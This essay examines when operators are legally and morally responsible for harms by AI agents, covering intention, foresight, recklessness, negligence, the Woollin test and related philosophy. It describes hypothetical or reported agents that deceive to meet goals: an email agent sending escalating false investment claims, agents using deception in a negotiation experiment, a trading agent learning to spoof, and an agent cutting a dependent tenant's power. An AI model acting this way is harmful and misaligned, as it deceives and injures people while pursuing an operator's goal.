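# Does foreseeing an outcome make an operator responsible for what an AI agent does?

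## Foresight, intention and three kinds of responsibility

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, such as a web browser or an email account, with little step-by-step direction. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent picks a destination, finds a room within the budget, pays for the flights and saves the boarding passes. The operator is the person or company that sets an agent to work by prompting, configuring or deploying it, which here is the person who asked for the holiday. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent product. A developer that runs its own agent is also an operator.

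An agent can do harm that its operator never explicitly asked for, because nobody approves each step. Whether the operator is responsible for that harm depends partly on what the operator expected and partly on what a reasonable person would have expected. Lawyers and philosophers were debating both long before the question arose for software.

### One instruction, four operators

Suppose an operator sells investments by email. The operator gives an agent the business's email account and a list of past customers, and types: "make me money this month." The agent's early messages bring in more money when they overstate the returns, so it overstates them further, and over three weeks it sends hundreds of false statements. People invest and lose their savings. (The Law Commission works through nearly the same facts, with a company whose AI system handles all messages to investors and whose staff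 read none of them first.)

Suppose four operators type the same words and the same emails go out, so the operators differ only in their states of mind.

Ana knows that only lies will sell her worthless investment, and she is counting on the agent to write them. This is direct intention, which means acting in order to bring about a result, either as an end or as a means. Ana's end is money and the lies are her means, so she intends both. The *Model Penal Code*, a template criminal statute that American legislatures can adopt, uses the word "purposely" for this state of mind and defines it by the person's "conscious object". Several states adopted the template, and New Jersey's criminal code (2022) follows its wording closely.

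Bilal has a sound investment to sell and would be glad if the agent sold it honestly. But he has given the agent this instruction in each of the last four months and has read its lies afterwards each time, so he knows it will lie again. Oblique intention means acting for another purpose while knowing that a result is virtually certain to follow, and English courts use the test from *Woollin* to decide when such knowledge can count as intention. The *Model Penal Code* separates purpose from knowledge, and under it Bilal acts "knowingly". LawShelf, a provider of law courses, illustrates the difference with a woman whose bomb destroys a plane carrying a hundred people, two of whom she wanted dead. She killed those two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly, since their survival would not have spoiled her plan.

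Carla suspects that the agent might lie, because she has read that agents with sales targets sometimes invent claims, but she needs the cash. Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A surgeon who knowingly takes a risk for good reason is not reckless, but Carla has no reason that her customers would accept.

Carla's case changes if a customer's complaint arrives in the second week, she guesses what it is about, and she mutes the inbox to avoid finding out. Deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one suspects is called wilful blindness. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. This rule covers existing facts, such as lies already in the sent folder. For a future result, the Code requires awareness that it is "practically certain". Carla can therefore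 count as knowing about last week's emails once she mutes the inbox, but muting it doesn't change what she knew on the day she typed the instruction.

Dan never thinks of this outcome. He imagines the agent finding new customers and perhaps trimming some costs. He can still be negligent, because negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take against a foreseeable harm, whether or not he foresaw it himself. To decide whether he was negligent, a court compares what he did with what a reasonable person would have done.

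Dan was not negligent either if a careful person would have done the same. He would then have to pay only under strict liability, a rare form of liability for harm that requires no proof of fault. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, lawyers and academics, published a non-binding statement on how English private law applies to harm from AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises it as saying that the current strict liability rules typically apply only where the AI is part of a physical product. Those rules do not cover Dan's emailing agent, though they may cover a household robot.

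### Foresight and foreseeability

Ana, Bilal and Carla each foresaw, with different degrees of confidence, what then happened. Foresight is a fact about what a particular person expected, and a prosecutor proves it like other facts, from messages, past conduct and testimony. Foreseeability is a standard based on what a reasonable person in that position would have expected, whether or not the actual person did.

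An outcome can be foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it. In a 2003 case described in e-lawresources' *R v G & R*, two boys aged 11 and 12 lit old newspapers outside a Co-op shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the papers would burn out. The fire spread to the shop and did over £1m of damage. Most adults would have seen the danger, but the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, quashed the boys' convictions. It held that a defendant is reckless in criminal damage only if they were aware of the risk and taking it was unreasonable in the circumstances known to them. This overruled the court's own decision of two decades earlier, under which failing to notice an obvious risk could be enough. *Recklessness*, a philosophical treatment of the older rule, describes a woman called Pat who misses a risk that any reasonable person would notice. She acts safely according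 to her own beliefs but creates an obvious risk according to a reasonable person's. Both descriptions are true, so courts need a rule for which one determines guilt.

An operator can also foresee an outcome that was not foreseeable. Suppose he is convinced that all software will steal from him, but has no evidence that this agent will. It has a spotless record and a narrow task, and a reasonable person would expect no trouble. A freak fault then causes it to empty his client's account. Although he foresaw the theft, he is probably not reckless, since a groundless fear does not make it unreasonable to go ahead.

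In negligence law, foreseeability covers more than the word suggests. The Law Commission imagines a cleaning robot that has passed an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant, for reasons nobody can discover. The maker would probably fail if it argued that the injury was unforeseeable, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism (though much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm). The maker's better defence is that it took every reasonable precaution. The Commission recognises that with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected", and that if every harm from an unpredictable machine is foreseeable, foreseeability no longer distinguishes one defendant from another. The dispute is then about how much care was enough.

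Some legal rules fall between the two ideas. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, discusses an autonomous weapon that mistakes a house for a sniper's nest and kills ten civilians. A commander is criminally responsible for a war crime by subordinates if the commander "knew or should have known" about it. Scherer explains that in practice this requires more than foreseeability, because the commander must have had actual information that put them on notice of that type of violation. A general awareness that machines make mistakes is not enough. Scherer also points out that courts in many American states no longer use foreseeability to decide whether a defendant legally caused an injury, and instead consider whether the defendant's conduct created or increased the risk.

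### Blame, punishment and compensation

An operator's responsibility can mean moral blame, criminal punishment or a duty to compensate. Moral blame depends on whether the operator treated others badly. The state imposes criminal punishment, which generally requires mens rea, the state of mind that the offence specifies. The duty to compensate concerns a loss that has already happened, and a court decides who should bear it.

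The answers differ in the example of the investment emails. Section 89 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement if the person making it intends to induce someone to enter certain investment agreements, or is reckless about whether the statement may do so. The example assumes that the agent's emails count as the operator's own statements.

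| Operator | State of mind | Moral blame | Punishment under section 89 | Duty to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Direct intention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bilal | Oblique intention | Yes | Yes, he knew | Yes |
| Carla | Recklessness | Yes, though less | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | Very likely |
| Dan | Negligence | Disputed | No | Likely, if a careful operator would have checked |

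As his row shows, Dan can owe his customers their savings without having committed a crime, because section 89 requires knowledge or recklessness and he had neither. Similarly, under the *Model Penal Code*'s general rule, where a statute names no mental state, purpose, knowledge or recklessness is enough, but negligence is not. Even where a crime can rest on negligence, the Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. Civil liability requires less fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, setting out that state's basic rule, describes a person as responsible for injuries caused by a "want of ordinary care or skill" as well as by wilful acts. Civil cases also require less proof. A claimant in an English civil court has to show that the case is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, so the same evidence about Carla's suspicions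 could be enough for her to lose a civil case but not for a jury to convict her.

The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. If nobody believes Ana's emails, there is no loss to compensate. She is as much to blame as before, and she has still made false statements to induce people to invest.

Philosophers disagree about whether Dan is to blame. One view is that people are to blame only for what they choose, and Dan never chose to risk anyone's savings because the danger did not occur to him. The opposing view is that what people fail to notice can show how little they care about others. If Dan would have spotted the danger at once had his own savings been at stake, his failure to spot it counts against him. That seems right if he never thought about his customers, but wrong if he had been up for three nights with a sick child. Negligence law mostly ignores this difference, which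 is tolerable when the only issue is who pays damages.

Carla's row is less certain than it looks, because the Law Commission thinks recklessness could be hard to prove on facts like these. The company in its hypothetical example knew that the system was writing to investors but didn't know of any particular false statement. If the system had been developed and tested well, the risk may have seemed so remote that taking it was not unreasonable. Gervais and Nay take a stricter view in *The Phantom Agent*. They had two AI agents negotiate a software licence against each other under broad instructions, and the agents used deception to get better terms. Gervais and Nay argue that as such evidence accumulates, it becomes harder for those who deploy agents to claim that they were unaware. This argument is persuasive when applied to a company that tests agents for a living, but it is weaker against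 a private user, because recklessness depends on what the particular operator actually knew. A published experiment is more relevant to negligence, since it bears on what a reasonable operator ought to know.

### Why the software itself does not answer

None of the rows in that table applies to the agent. An AI system has no legal personality, which means that in law it cannot hold rights, owe duties or own property. Nobody can sue it or prosecute it. The Law Commission concludes that a claimant or prosecutor must find a person or company to hold accountable, and warns of "liability gaps" where there may be no such person or company.

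Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, argues that law is a social construct and that legislatures can attach responsibility to whatever they like. Companies, for example, have no minds of their own but have many liabilities. Waltermann therefore rejects the first premise of a common argument, which holds that only beings with certain characteristics, such as consciousness or free will, can be legally responsible, and that AI systems cannot be because they lack them. Waltermann is surely right about this, but it only shows that lawmakers could make an AI system a legal person, and they would still need a reason to do so.

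The practical reasons, however, mostly count against holding the AI itself responsible. A court order to pay is useless against a defendant without money, and Gervais and Nay add that punishment is ineffective against an agent that can reappear as another copy. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises a further problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could split a business among many of them, each with very little capital, and keep most of the protection from liability. Ana would benefit from such a rule. Waltermann replies that a legislature could hold the AI system and the people behind it responsible together. But those people would then pay everything, and it is hard to see what adding the AI system as a defendant would achieve.

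American legislators have begun to settle the question by statute. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where, since 2022, legislators have introduced bills that deny AI systems consciousness or personhood or make related provisions. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Some sponsors have religious motives, but accountability is also a recurring motive. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The article objects to making these laws permanent and proposes an expiry date, after which legislators would have to look at the science again, but it does not object to keeping companies liable until then.

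### Harm that comes after the operator has stopped acting

Dan typed five words and went to bed, and he had done nothing more for two weeks when the agent wrote its worst email. He can still have caused the harm, though it may seem odd to say so, because people have always been able to cause things that happen after they act. The woman with the bomb was nowhere near the plane when it exploded, and the boys had left before the fire reached the shop.

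Unlike a bomb, which does what its maker built it to do, an AI agent selects its own steps. In 2024 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners. Farrar (2026) reports in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that it told them they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips, an answer nobody at City Hall had written. Farrar describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to think of such systems as dogs, which also move under their own power and surprise their owners. Under medieval English law, responsibility for an animal's acts depended on how dangerous it was and whether it had an owner who could be held to account. On that scheme, the chatbot is comparable to a fairly harmless dog with a known owner, so the city is liable for the harm it causes.

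Lawyers deal with the gap in time by asking two questions about causation. They first ask whether the harm would have happened without what the operator did. If it would not have, they ask whether a later event, called an intervening act, broke the link. An operator might argue that the agent's own unpredicted choice was an intervening act. Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred the simplest form of that argument. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system "autonomously caused the harm", but may still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. The UK taskforce reaches a similar position for England. In a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it says that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously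 "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

Because an agent may act long after it is deployed, Gervais and Nay look at what the operator knew or suspected at deployment. Dan was asleep when the agent wrote the email, and what the agent knew then is irrelevant because the agent is not the one being held responsible. But if an agent runs for a month, its operator can stop it at any time during that month, so what he learns after deployment matters too. If Dan opens the sent folder on day ten, reads three of the emails and leaves the agent running, he is in Bilal's position from then on.

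## The Woollin judgment: when a foreseen result counts as intended

Bilal knew that his agent would lie, and that knowledge was enough for an offence under section 89. Some more serious crimes require intention. In England and Wales, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, and causing grievous bodily harm (really serious injury) with intent to do so is a separate offence. When a defendant may have foreseen such a result without wanting it, English judges can direct the jury using the test from the House of Lords judgment in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998).

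### The facts and the ruling

Woollin lost his temper with his three-month-old son and threw him onto a hard surface. The child's skull fractured and he died. Prosecutors charged Woollin with murder but accepted that he had not wanted to kill his son or to injure him seriously, so the verdict depended on what he had foreseen.

The trial judge explained this to the jury in two incompatible ways. As the House of Lords later recounted, he first said that the jurors could not infer an intention to cause serious harm unless such harm was a virtual certainty and Woollin had known it was. After an overnight break, he told them they could find the intention if Woollin must have realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jury convicted Woollin of murder.

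The Lords quashed that conviction and substituted manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the leading speech, said that the phrase "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. Under the test he approved, a jury may find that a defendant intended a result he did not want only if it is sure that the result was virtually certain to follow from his actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

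The test depends on what the defendant himself foresaw. Woollin's defence was that he never thought about the consequences. If that was true, he did not intend serious harm, however obvious the danger would have been to an onlooker. Lord Steyn did not think the evidence clearly established murder, so he would not uphold a conviction reached after a faulty jury direction.

### How the courts reached virtual certainty

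The courts took nearly forty years to settle on that level of foresight. In *Smith* (1961), a driver trying to avoid arrest drove off with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman died. The Lords held that the driver had foreseen whatever a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen, which in effect made foreseeability the test instead of foresight. Parliament reversed this in 1967, and since then juries have had to decide what the defendant actually intended or foresaw.

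That left open how likely the defendant had to think the result was. In *Hyam* (1975) a woman burned down the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. The Lords upheld her murder conviction by three votes to two, but the majority disagreed about how much foresight was needed. One judge required her to have foreseen death or serious injury as highly probable, another as probable, and the third thought it enough that she had realised there was a serious risk of either.

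*Moloney* (1985) narrowed the law. A soldier had shot his stepfather during a drunken contest to see who could load and fire a shotgun faster. Lord Bridge said that foresight could establish intention only if the probability was little short of overwhelming. He gave the example of a man who boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester and so intends to travel there, even if he is only trying to escape pursuit and Manchester is the last place he wants to be. But the question Lord Bridge suggested for juries was whether the result was a "natural consequence" of the act, with no mention of probability. Within a year a jury had used it to convict two striking miners who pushed a concrete block off a bridge and killed a taxi driver. The miners said they had only meant to block the road, and the appeal courts held that the question had been misleading.

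Lord Lane gave a better jury direction in *Nedrick* (1986), where a man had poured paraffin through the front door of a house and set it alight, killing a child. The facts were almost the same as in *Hyam*, but Lord Lane's direction required a virtual certainty. The House of Lords approved that direction in *Woollin*, changing one word.

Lord Steyn admitted that the test allows some dangerous people to avoid a murder conviction. For example, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn answered that a judge can still pass a life sentence for manslaughter. That is a fair answer for homicide, but it is less useful for crimes with no lesser offence, where a defendant who foresaw the result as merely likely is acquitted.

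### Whether foresight is intention or only evidence of it

Lord Lane had told juries when they could "infer" intention. In the House of Lords, Lord Steyn changed the word to "find", agreeing with three academic critics that "infer" made the direction less clear. Lawyers have disagreed ever since about the effect of the change. On one reading, foreseeing a result as virtually certain counts as intending it. On the other, the foresight is only evidence, and the jury must still decide whether the person intended the result.

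Lord Steyn's statement that the effect of the direction is that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result" supports the first reading. The direction's wording supports the other reading, because it bars jurors from finding intention *unless* there was foresight. This makes foresight necessary but not sufficient, just as a minimum driving age of seventeen does not give everyone over that age a licence.

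The Court of Appeal took the second reading in *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003). The defendants had thrown a youth from a bridge into a river, where he drowned, and the trial judge had treated foresight of certain death as intention. The Court held that the judge had turned a rule of evidence into a rule of law. It still upheld the murder convictions, and remarked that the two rules differ very little when the defendant must have foreseen the result as virtually certain.

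Trial judges now use wording that fits the second reading. *The Crown Court Compendium Part I* (Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues, 2024) gives judges model questions to put to the jury when a defendant has set fire to a house and says he only wanted to frighten the person inside. The jurors first decide whether he meant to kill or seriously injure. If they are not sure that he did, they decide whether death or serious injury was virtually certain, and then whether he realised it was. If they answer yes to both, they still have to decide whether, given those answers, he intended that result.

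The jurors seem to have nothing left to decide at that point. They have already considered whether he was trying to hurt anyone, and they were not sure. They also know what he foresaw. Either his foresight changes their minds about what he was trying to do, or they are applying some wider idea of intention that nobody has defined for them.

Defenders of this arrangement say it leaves room for mercy. A father might throw his daughter from the window of a burning house because she will die if she stays. Serious injury from the fall is virtually certain, and he knows it. If she dies, the jury can still acquit him of murder because it is free not to find intention. But two juries could treat identical defendants differently while both following the direction. An express exception for people trying to prevent a worse harm would protect the father more reliably.

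In 2005 the Law Commission consulted on two models for defining intention, and its final report the next year preferred the one that leaves the jury free to decide. The government did not act on the Commission's proposals for the homicide offences. The Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025) repeats its old description of homicide law as a "rickety structure set upon shaky foundations". The Law Commission (2026) has provisionally proposed two degrees of murder. The first would require an intention to kill, and the second would cover killings by someone who intended serious injury. A man like Woollin could be guilty of murder only in the second degree, and only if a jury found that he had intended serious injury.

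Lord Steyn confined his ruling to murder and said that "intent" need not mean the same thing everywhere, but Maddison and colleagues note that courts now appear to apply the test across the criminal law. They also say that judges rarely need it, because a direction on direct intention is usually enough.

### Purpose and knowledge in American law

The American *Model Penal Code* avoids much of this difficulty by making it murder to kill either "purposely or knowingly". A jury could therefore convict the woman who bombed the plane of all hundred murders without finding that she intended more than two of them.

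Having two words also lets a legislature choose between them. The Code treats someone as an accomplice only if they act with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. A company that rents out an AI agent, knowing that one customer will use it for fraud but caring only about the fee, is not an accomplice under that rule, although it may commit some other offence. American financial law likewise bans "spoofing", which means placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before execution. Traders cancel orders all the time, so the crime depends on the trader's intent when placing the order, and under the regulator's guidance recklessness is not enough. If a bank tells a trading agent only to make money and the agent learns to spoof by itself, prosecutors may find that no human had the necessary intent.

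### Bentham, Sidgwick and Anscombe

The idea of oblique intention comes from Jeremy Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he discussed the death of King William II, who was killed by an arrow in 1100. If the archer shot at a stag while realising that he was just as likely to hit the king, Bentham considered the killing intentional, "but obliquely so". For Bentham, a result is directly intentional if the prospect of it helped move the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person thought it likely but was not motivated by it. His definition is much wider than the modern test, since an English court today would treat an archer who saw even odds of hitting the king as reckless.

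In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick proposed that, in exact moral or legal discussion, "intention" should cover every consequence a person foresees as certain or probable. He reasoned that people cannot escape responsibility for a bad result by saying they did not want it. By his definition, Bilal intends his agent's lies, and so does Carla if she thought them probable.

Elizabeth Anscombe attacked this view in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) with the example of a man who has a duty to support a child. He might stop paying because he is tired of it. Or he might have to choose between doing something disgraceful and going to prison, and choose prison, knowing that the child will go without. If Sidgwick is right, the man is equally responsible for the child's loss in both cases. Anscombe thought this was false. She also thought it was corrupting, because the man would then have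 to weigh the disgraceful act against the child's loss and could reason his way into doing it.

Her own account in *Intention* (1957) starts from the question "Why?". A person acting intentionally can say why, and their answers set out their ends and the means by which they hope to reach them. If you ask Bilal why he is running the agent, he will say he wants to sell his investment. The lies do not help explain what he is doing, so he foresees them without intending them.

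Anscombe seems right about what "intended" means. But Sidgwick's worry about excuses does not depend on that word, since one can deny that Bilal intended the lies and still hold him responsible for letting them happen. The *Model Penal Code* similarly treats knowledge as a basis for criminal liability separate from purpose.

The doctrine of double effect gives the distinction moral weight. It holds that people may sometimes cause harm as a side effect that they may not cause as an end or a means. The doctrine descends from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to control the pain, even if the doctor foresees that it could shorten the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to end the pain. The act must be otherwise permissible, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm. Bilal cannot rely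 on the doctrine, because a month's sales do not justify defrauding his customers.

### Two bombers and three tests

Michael Bratman made it possible to check the distinction. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he compared two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to kill the children in a school so that the terrified population will force its government to surrender. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory next door to the school, and he knows the explosion will kill the children. He has thought about this and decided to go ahead. Both pilots expect the same number of deaths with the same confidence.

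Bratman argued that an intention has three roles in a person's planning, and that the children's deaths have those roles only in Terror Bomber's planning. First, an intention sets problems to solve. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, perhaps by choosing the hour when the school is full, but Strategic Bomber does not. Second, an intention rules out conflicting plans. If a troop movement would help the war but cause the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has to reject it or give up his plan, while Strategic Bomber can order it. Third, an intention guides how a person responds to change. If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber will follow them, but Strategic Bomber will still fly to the factory.

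These tests suit people who instruct agents, because there is a record of what an operator rejects, corrects and asks for again. Ana would have told her agent to stop if it had started sending honest emails, but Bilal would have been pleased.

Jonathan Bennett objected that Terror Bomber can redescribe his plan. He needs only for the enemy to believe that the children are dead until the war is over, and he would not mind if they then came back to life. He might say that their actual deaths are an unfortunate side effect of making them appear dead. If that works, almost any means can become a side effect, and the distinction between the two pilots disappears. A critic can also turn a side effect into part of the aim by describing Strategic Bomber's aim as "destroying everything within two hundred metres", which includes the school.

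Anscombe responded in *War and Murder* (1961) that it is nonsense to pretend that you do not intend the means you take to your end. She states the conclusion but doesn't say where the means stop. Warren Quinn gave a more useful reply in 1989, arguing that it does not matter whether Terror Bomber intends death under that exact description. Terror Bomber intends to involve the children in an explosion that he knows will kill them, and he needs them in it for his plan to work. Strategic Bomber doesn't need them there at all. Bratman's tests support this, since Terror Bomber would follow the children to the next building however he chose to describe his aim. The redescription of Strategic Bomber fails too, because he would make no effort to hit the school if the factory stood somewhere else.

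Quinn's reply preserves the moral distinction in the clear cases but doesn't settle the hard ones in between. *Woollin* lets the criminal law avoid this problem, because a jury can find intention from the defendant's knowledge that his bomb would kill the children, even if he says he meant only to make them seem dead.

### The chairman experiment

Jurors bring their own idea of intention to court, and experiments suggest it differs from the philosophers' ideas. In 2003 Joshua Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and has the predicted effect.

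When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23 per cent said he had helped intentionally. His knowledge and indifference were the same in both stories, which differed only in whether the side effect was good or bad.

The result has held up well. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 as part of *Many Labs 2*, a large project to replicate findings in psychology, and found an even larger difference than Knobe had. Their study had nearly 8,000 participants from many countries. Professional training does not remove the difference. Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde reported in 2017 that professional judges' answers also depended on whether a side effect was good or bad, and that the judges were more willing to call it intentional the worse it was.

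Researchers disagree about the explanation. Knobe holds that moral judgement is part of how people apply the concept of acting intentionally. Others think people say "intentionally" because they want to blame the chairman and have no better word for it. Richard Holton suggested that the two stories differ because a person who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, while a person who happens to comply with a norm, without caring about it, does not comply intentionally.

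The wording of the question also matters. Hugh McCann found in 2005 that people were readier to say that the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally" than that he "intended" to harm it. English jurors have to decide what a defendant intended, so the experiment is an uncertain guide to their verdicts. Still, Maddison and colleagues advise judges to avoid defining the word where they can, because it is ordinary English. An operator who tells an agent "I don't care how you do it, just raise profits" sounds much like the chairman, and jurors may hold that indifference against him even if the harm was never part of his plan.

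### Intention in symbols

Testing software for intent requires more exact definitions than a jury uses. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, describes oblique intent as a necessary addition to the law, because direct intent does not cover every case that deserves the most serious charges. Ashton later drew definitions from criminal law for algorithms that learn how to behave, and these definitions work equally well for people. In the table below, *D* is the person or system, *a* is an action, *X = x* is the result in question, *Y = y* is some other result, and the arrow means "causes".

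| Kind of intent | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Some *a′* ≠ *a* is available; *D* can observe or infer *X = x*; on *D*'s estimate, *a* → (*X = x*) is possible; *D* aims at *X = x* | *D* had a choice, could tell whether the result had happened, thought the action could produce it, and was trying to produce it |
| Means-end | *D* directly intends *Y = y* through *a⁺*; *a* ⊂ *a⁺*; *a* → (*X = x*); *Y = y* only if *X = x* | *D* is pursuing a goal through a series of actions, and some of them produce a result without which the goal is impossible |
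| Oblique | *D* intends *Y = y* through *a*; (*Y = y*) is not ¬(*X = x*); *D* is almost certain that *a* → (*X = x*), or that *a* and (*Y = y*) → (*X = x*) | *D* is pursuing something else, is not trying to prevent the result or anything it depends on, and is almost certain that the result will come with the action or with success |

Ashton applies these definitions to an algorithm that recommends videos and whose goal is to keep people on the site. Suppose it learns that angry users stay longer. If they stay only because they are angry, the anger is a means, and the algorithm intends it just as it intends the longer visits. If the videos that hold their attention almost always make them angry, but the anger doesn't make them stay longer, the anger is an oblique result. If those videos anger only some users, the anger is neither a means nor an oblique result.

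The father at the window does not meet the condition about not trying to prevent the result, because his purpose is to keep his daughter alive. He therefore does not obliquely intend her death, even if she has almost no chance of surviving the fall. The condition is less useful for showing that he did not intend her broken bones, since avoiding them was never his goal.

"Aims at" is the weak point in the definition of direct intent because it means almost the same as "intends". Ashton offers an alternative that could be tested by experiment: *D* aims at a result if *D* would do something else were that result impossible to reach through *a*. Ana meets this test, because she would have no use for an agent that could only tell the truth. But the test misses people who act for two reasons. Suppose a man burns down his warehouse both for the insurance money and to ruin the tenant whose stock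 is inside. He would still start the fire if the stock were safe, so on this test he isn't aiming to ruin the tenant.

### Committing a crime through something that cannot be guilty

Even if an operator has the necessary intention, the agent carried out the harmful act. The law ordinarily treats someone who gets another person to commit a crime as an accomplice, but an accomplice needs a guilty party to assist, and an AI agent cannot be guilty of a crime.

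The doctrine of innocent agency fills the same gap among human beings. The law treats a person who commits a crime through someone who cannot be guilty, such as a young child or an unwitting messenger, as having committed it directly. In an 1840 English case, Catherine Michael, who wanted her baby dead, gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby did not need it and left it on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges held that Michael was guilty of murder.

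Michael resembles an operator who prompts an agent to commit a crime. She started the events with a fixed purpose, and the death resulted from a choice she neither made nor predicted. The child's choice did not relieve her of responsibility, because he was too young to be responsible himself. An AI agent's choice of method should not relieve an operator either, when the agent delivers the result the operator wanted.

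The match is not exact, because the equivalent rule in the *Model Penal Code* applies to someone who causes an "innocent or irresponsible person" to act, and an AI agent is not a person. But a prosecutor may not need the rule. An operator who uses software to commit a crime can be directly guilty, just as an arsonist who uses paraffin is. The 1840 case is mainly useful against a defendant who argues that an AI agent differs from paraffin because it makes choices.

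Some crimes are hard to treat this way because the law defines them by what a person does personally. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor signalled to the driver that it was safe to reverse, and the bus hit two pedestrians. The driver had not been careless, so the conductor had not assisted careless driving, and the conductor had not been driving himself. A passenger who gives an AI system a destination may be in a similar position.

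Innocent agency attributes the act to the operator, but the prosecution must still prove the operator's state of mind. If Michael had honestly believed that the bottle held medicine, she would have had no intention to kill, whoever gave it to the baby. The prosecution must also prove causation. Maddison and colleagues advise that when a new act has intervened, jurors should decide whether a sensible person, knowing what the defendant knew, could have foreseen that it might follow. So an operator who intended a harm can still dispute causation if no sensible person could have foreseen how it came about.

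### Three prompts

Suppose a landlord's AI agent controls the electricity in a small block of flats. The landlord knows that the tenant in flat 4 cannot leave her bed and depends on a breathing machine with no battery. The agent cuts off her supply, and she suffers serious brain damage. Prosecutors charge the landlord with causing grievous bodily harm with intent, an offence for which recklessness is not enough.

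In one version he typed: "Make the woman in flat 4 ill enough to go into hospital, so that I can let the flat." He wants the rent, and her illness is his means of getting it, so he directly intends it. It makes no difference that he left the method to the agent, because the crime concerns the result he intended. On Bratman's account, he set the problem of how to injure her and gave it to the agent to solve. If the agent had reported that she now had a spare battery, he would have wanted another plan. Whether he expected the agent to succeed doesn't matter either, since a person can intend a result they think unlikely. If the agent refuses, he may still be guilty of an attempt, provided sending the prompt was more than mere preparation.

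Now suppose he typed, "Keep the building's electricity use at zero from midnight to six, and let nobody override it." He wants an energy-saving rebate and bears the tenant no ill will, but he knows that zero use will stop her machine and what will happen to her when it stops. Under *Woollin*, a jury may find that he intended serious injury. Under Bratman's tests he did not, because he would have sent the same prompt if she had been staying with her sister that night. A prosecutor might argue that her injury was a means because stopping the machine was part of reaching zero. That would reopen the argument about redescription, which the virtual certainty test makes it unnecessary to settle.

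The unreliability of AI agents complicates this version. If the landlord knows that the agent fails to carry out such instructions one night in three, sending the prompt no longer makes her injury virtually certain. It is virtually certain only if the agent succeeds. The usual English direction does not clearly cover him, and its exception for an "unforeseen intervention" does not change this, because he foresaw that the agent might fail. The Law Commission's 1993 draft dealt with the problem by covering results that a person knows would occur in the ordinary course of events if their main purpose succeeded. Ashton's definition of oblique intent has a similar clause. This is surely the better rule, since someone who plants a bomb on a plane should not escape a finding of intention because he knew the detonator might fail.

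In the last version he typed "Cut the electricity bill by a third." He thinks the agent will probably switch off some circuits at night, and that hers may well be among them. Sidgwick would say he intended her injury if he thought it probable, and Bentham would say he intended it obliquely. An English jury could not find that he intended it, because even a high probability falls short of virtual certainty. He is at most reckless, but he can still be guilty of the lesser offence of inflicting grievous bodily harm, which requires only that he foresaw some injury, however slight, and took the risk. Its maximum sentence is five years in prison, compared with life for the offence that requires intent. Recklessness is also enough for other crimes, including one under the main American hacking statute. A landlord who refuses to read the agent's plan because he suspects what is in it may face an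 allegation of wilful blindness.

The tenant's injuries are the same in all three versions. But the more the landlord leaves for the agent to decide, the less certain he can be of any particular result, and the harder it is to prove that he intended the injuries.

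## The delegation experiments: vague instructions and chosen ignorance

The landlord who asked only for a smaller electricity bill left the method to his agent, which made it hard to prove he intended the tenant's injuries. Someone who wants a harmful result could leave the method open for that reason. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, grouped into four main studies, on how people behave when a machine can cheat on their behalf.

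### Reporting a die roll through a machine

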